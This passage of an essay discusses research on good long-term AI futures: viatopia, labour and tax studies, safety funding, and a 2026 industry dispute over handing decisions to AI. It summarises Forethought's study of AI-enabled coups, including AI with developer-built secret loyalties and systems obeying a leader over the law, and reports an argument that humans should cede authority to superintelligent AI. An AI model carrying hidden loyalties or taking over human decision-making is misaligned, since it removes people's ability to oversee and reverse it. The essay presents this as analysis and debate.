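An obvious objection is that people disagree about what a good future is. MacAskill suggests aiming for what he calls *viatopia*, a state of society from which people can find their way to a very good future. He thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best future looks like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. In Forethought's introduction to the essays, he says viatopia plausibly means very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful reflection before major decisions.

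This also helps answer the objection that later generations will know better, since it leaves them the choice. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree not to send settlers' probes beyond the Solar System until people have had time to think about who should own other stars. The proposal doesn't avoid all moral disagreement. Someone who believes that people's salvation depends on the one true religion may not want a society that keeps every moral view under consideration.

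Even if we leave the question to AI, developers still have to decide first what kind of adviser the AI will be. It might tell a president whatever the president wants to hear, or it might point out the strongest arguments against a plan. Somebody also has to decide in advance how the AI should handle conflicts in its instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask, for example, what a system told to obey both the president and the constitution should do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional.

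Another objection is that nobody can predict effects over centuries. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, accepted the principles' claim that AI could transform life on Earth but thought it impossible to predict how. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many of the twentieth century's main challenges were far from foreseeable in 1925.

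Some effects do last, though, when people design a rule to be hard to change. In 1787 the small American states insisted on having as many senators as the large ones, and under the constitution no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. More than two centuries later, this still gives small states extra power, as their delegates intended, although they could not have known that California would have over 60 times as many people as Wyoming. So the direction of an effect can be predictable even when its size isn't. Such cases are rare, and they are a reason to work on the rules for making decisions rather than on detailed plans for a good society.

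### Studies of work, taxes and power

Much of the research that would help is factual, so people who disagree about the ideal future can use the same results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used the payroll records of millions of American workers to compare jobs that AI can largely do, such as programming and customer service, with jobs it can't, such as caring for patients at home. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed, even after accounting for problems that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same jobs had no such decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people used AI to replace work rather than to help with it.

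By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours in Denmark two years after the release of ChatGPT, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Both results can be true, because an average over all workers can hide a fall in hiring of the youngest, and Danish employers may also behave differently from American ones.

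In May 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said of AI's effect on entry-level office jobs, "I thought there would have been more impact" by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). This is a reason to measure effects as they happen instead of relying on forecasts, although a small effect in the first few years doesn't rule out a large one later.

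In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood used economic models of taxation to study how governments could raise money if AI did nearly all the work. Governments now raise most of their money by taxing what people earn and buy. At first, they could tax spending instead of wages, since the owners of AI would still buy things. If AI systems eventually used most of the economy's output to build more AI, taxing spending would not raise enough either, and governments would have to tax the systems directly. Taxing them too heavily too soon would slow their growth and leave less to tax later. The result depends on the models' assumptions and doesn't predict when any of this will happen, but a finance ministry could use it to decide which tax to prepare next.

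In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought studied how AI could concentrate power. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, elite soldiers in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Davidson and his colleagues found three main ways AI could remove this protection: military or government AI that obeys a leader rather than the law, AI with a secret loyalty that its developer has built in, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. They recommend that outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties and that no one be able to direct them alone.

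The analysis describes possible routes to a coup but does not estimate how often anyone would take them. It shows how research on good outcomes can proceed without a shared idea of utopia, since people of almost every political view want to prevent a coup.

AI companies have begun work of this kind too. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a small Strategic Futures team. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) describes the team's main question as "how should free society be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency". A company that sells AI has an interest in the answer, so other people need to study the question as well.

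### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, who leads that team, helped start a public argument over whether people should hand decisions to AI that makes those decisions better than they do. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he attacked a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will increasingly run companies and governments. He said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "What we lack instead is a positive vision for our institutional future". In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), the published version of the lecture, Ball feared that one emergency after another would leave little time for such questions.

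Ball argued against inevitability on the grounds that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by 2026. This is stronger evidence against their timing than against their conclusion. He admitted that he could be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people, people might have to give up much of liberalism.

Other executives addressed the same theme in November. Altman said that if curing cancer means "you are going to lose all agency and control", that is "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

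Neither of them named Anthropic, but Mills (2026) reported three days later, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that both were responding to a view common inside that company. Some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, it is irrational or even unethical to refuse. They compared this with self-driving cars, which people should use if they crash less often than human drivers.

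Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that when lives depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he opposed letting AI govern society but thought that letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug could save lives. Axios stood by its report.

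He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

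Some of the quotations make the two sides look further apart than they were. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will give orders to people and to other AI. Mills explains that Amodei was describing a research laboratory where AI takes the professor's place and people take the students'. Everyone in the dispute said people should stay in control, and all their companies sell systems that do more and more without supervision.

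Amodei's distinction is useful, but it blurs once AI does enough tasks. Deciding one application for housing benefit is a task, but an AI that decides every application and appeal and also drafts the rules is governing housing, whether or not anyone voted for that. MacAskill and Moorhouse, drawing on Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describe the same danger. People can end up with little influence even if each decision to hand more over to AI is voluntary and sensible.

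The comparison with self-driving cars also leaves out how hard it can be to reverse a handover to AI. If the cars turn out badly, a city can let people drive again because many residents will still know how, but it is harder to take back a tax system that no living official understands. People therefore need to know whether they could take back control, as well as whether AI makes better decisions. Accident rates and similar records can be used to compare decisions, while testing whether people could take back control requires something like a fire drill, in which an office runs for a week without its AI.

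Research can't settle how much better AI's decisions would have to be before people should give up making them. Amodei answered that some decisions should stay with people even if AI would make them better. The sixteenth Asilomar principle, which he signed in 2017, is that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The principle doesn't specify what people should choose, so Wang and Altman could both agree with it.

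Anthropic faces that choice itself. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its successors, and that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do so entirely on its own. According to The Straits Times, he did not say where the limit should be. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

### How much of this research there is

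In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and 22 others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

A third is a round number that they did not derive from a model, but one can think 2% is too little without accepting it. If returns are roughly logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt suggested, going from 2% to 4% does as much good as going from 16% to 32%, though the increase is only an eighth as large.

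The number of people working on AI safety has grown. Garfinkel thought in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people worked on it with the very long term in mind. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy and other subjects. McAleese's definition is broader than Garfinkel's, so the true growth is smaller than elevenfold. By comparison, OpenAI employed several thousand people in 2025, though many of them were not researchers.

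The gap in money is wider. Outside grants for AI safety came to very roughly $100 million in 2024. That year, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research, according to the research group Epoch AI. A third of that would be about $1.7 billion, or about 17 times the grants. Axios reports that Meta projected at least $125 billion in capital spending on AI for 2026. Much of that will go to serving customers rather than research, but less than a thousandth of it would match the 2024 grants.

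These comparisons leave out companies' own spending on safety, which they rarely publish. Safety spending is also hard to define. Preference learning made chat models both safer and more useful, so a company could get much closer to a third by relabeling existing work as safety. Enforcing the target would require rules about what counts and auditors to check compliance.

No major AI company is known to have adopted the target. OpenAI had similarly pledged, in July 2023, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The proposal in *Science* appeared three days later. Public funders have since spent more, but the £27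 million for alignment research in AISI's programme is about 2% of a third of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. More than 106,000 people have signed it.

Almost all these figures cover work on preventing harm. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on making good futures better is 10 to 100 times more neglected. If they are right, McAleese's figure of 1,100 people implies that the equivalent of 11 to 110 people are doing it.
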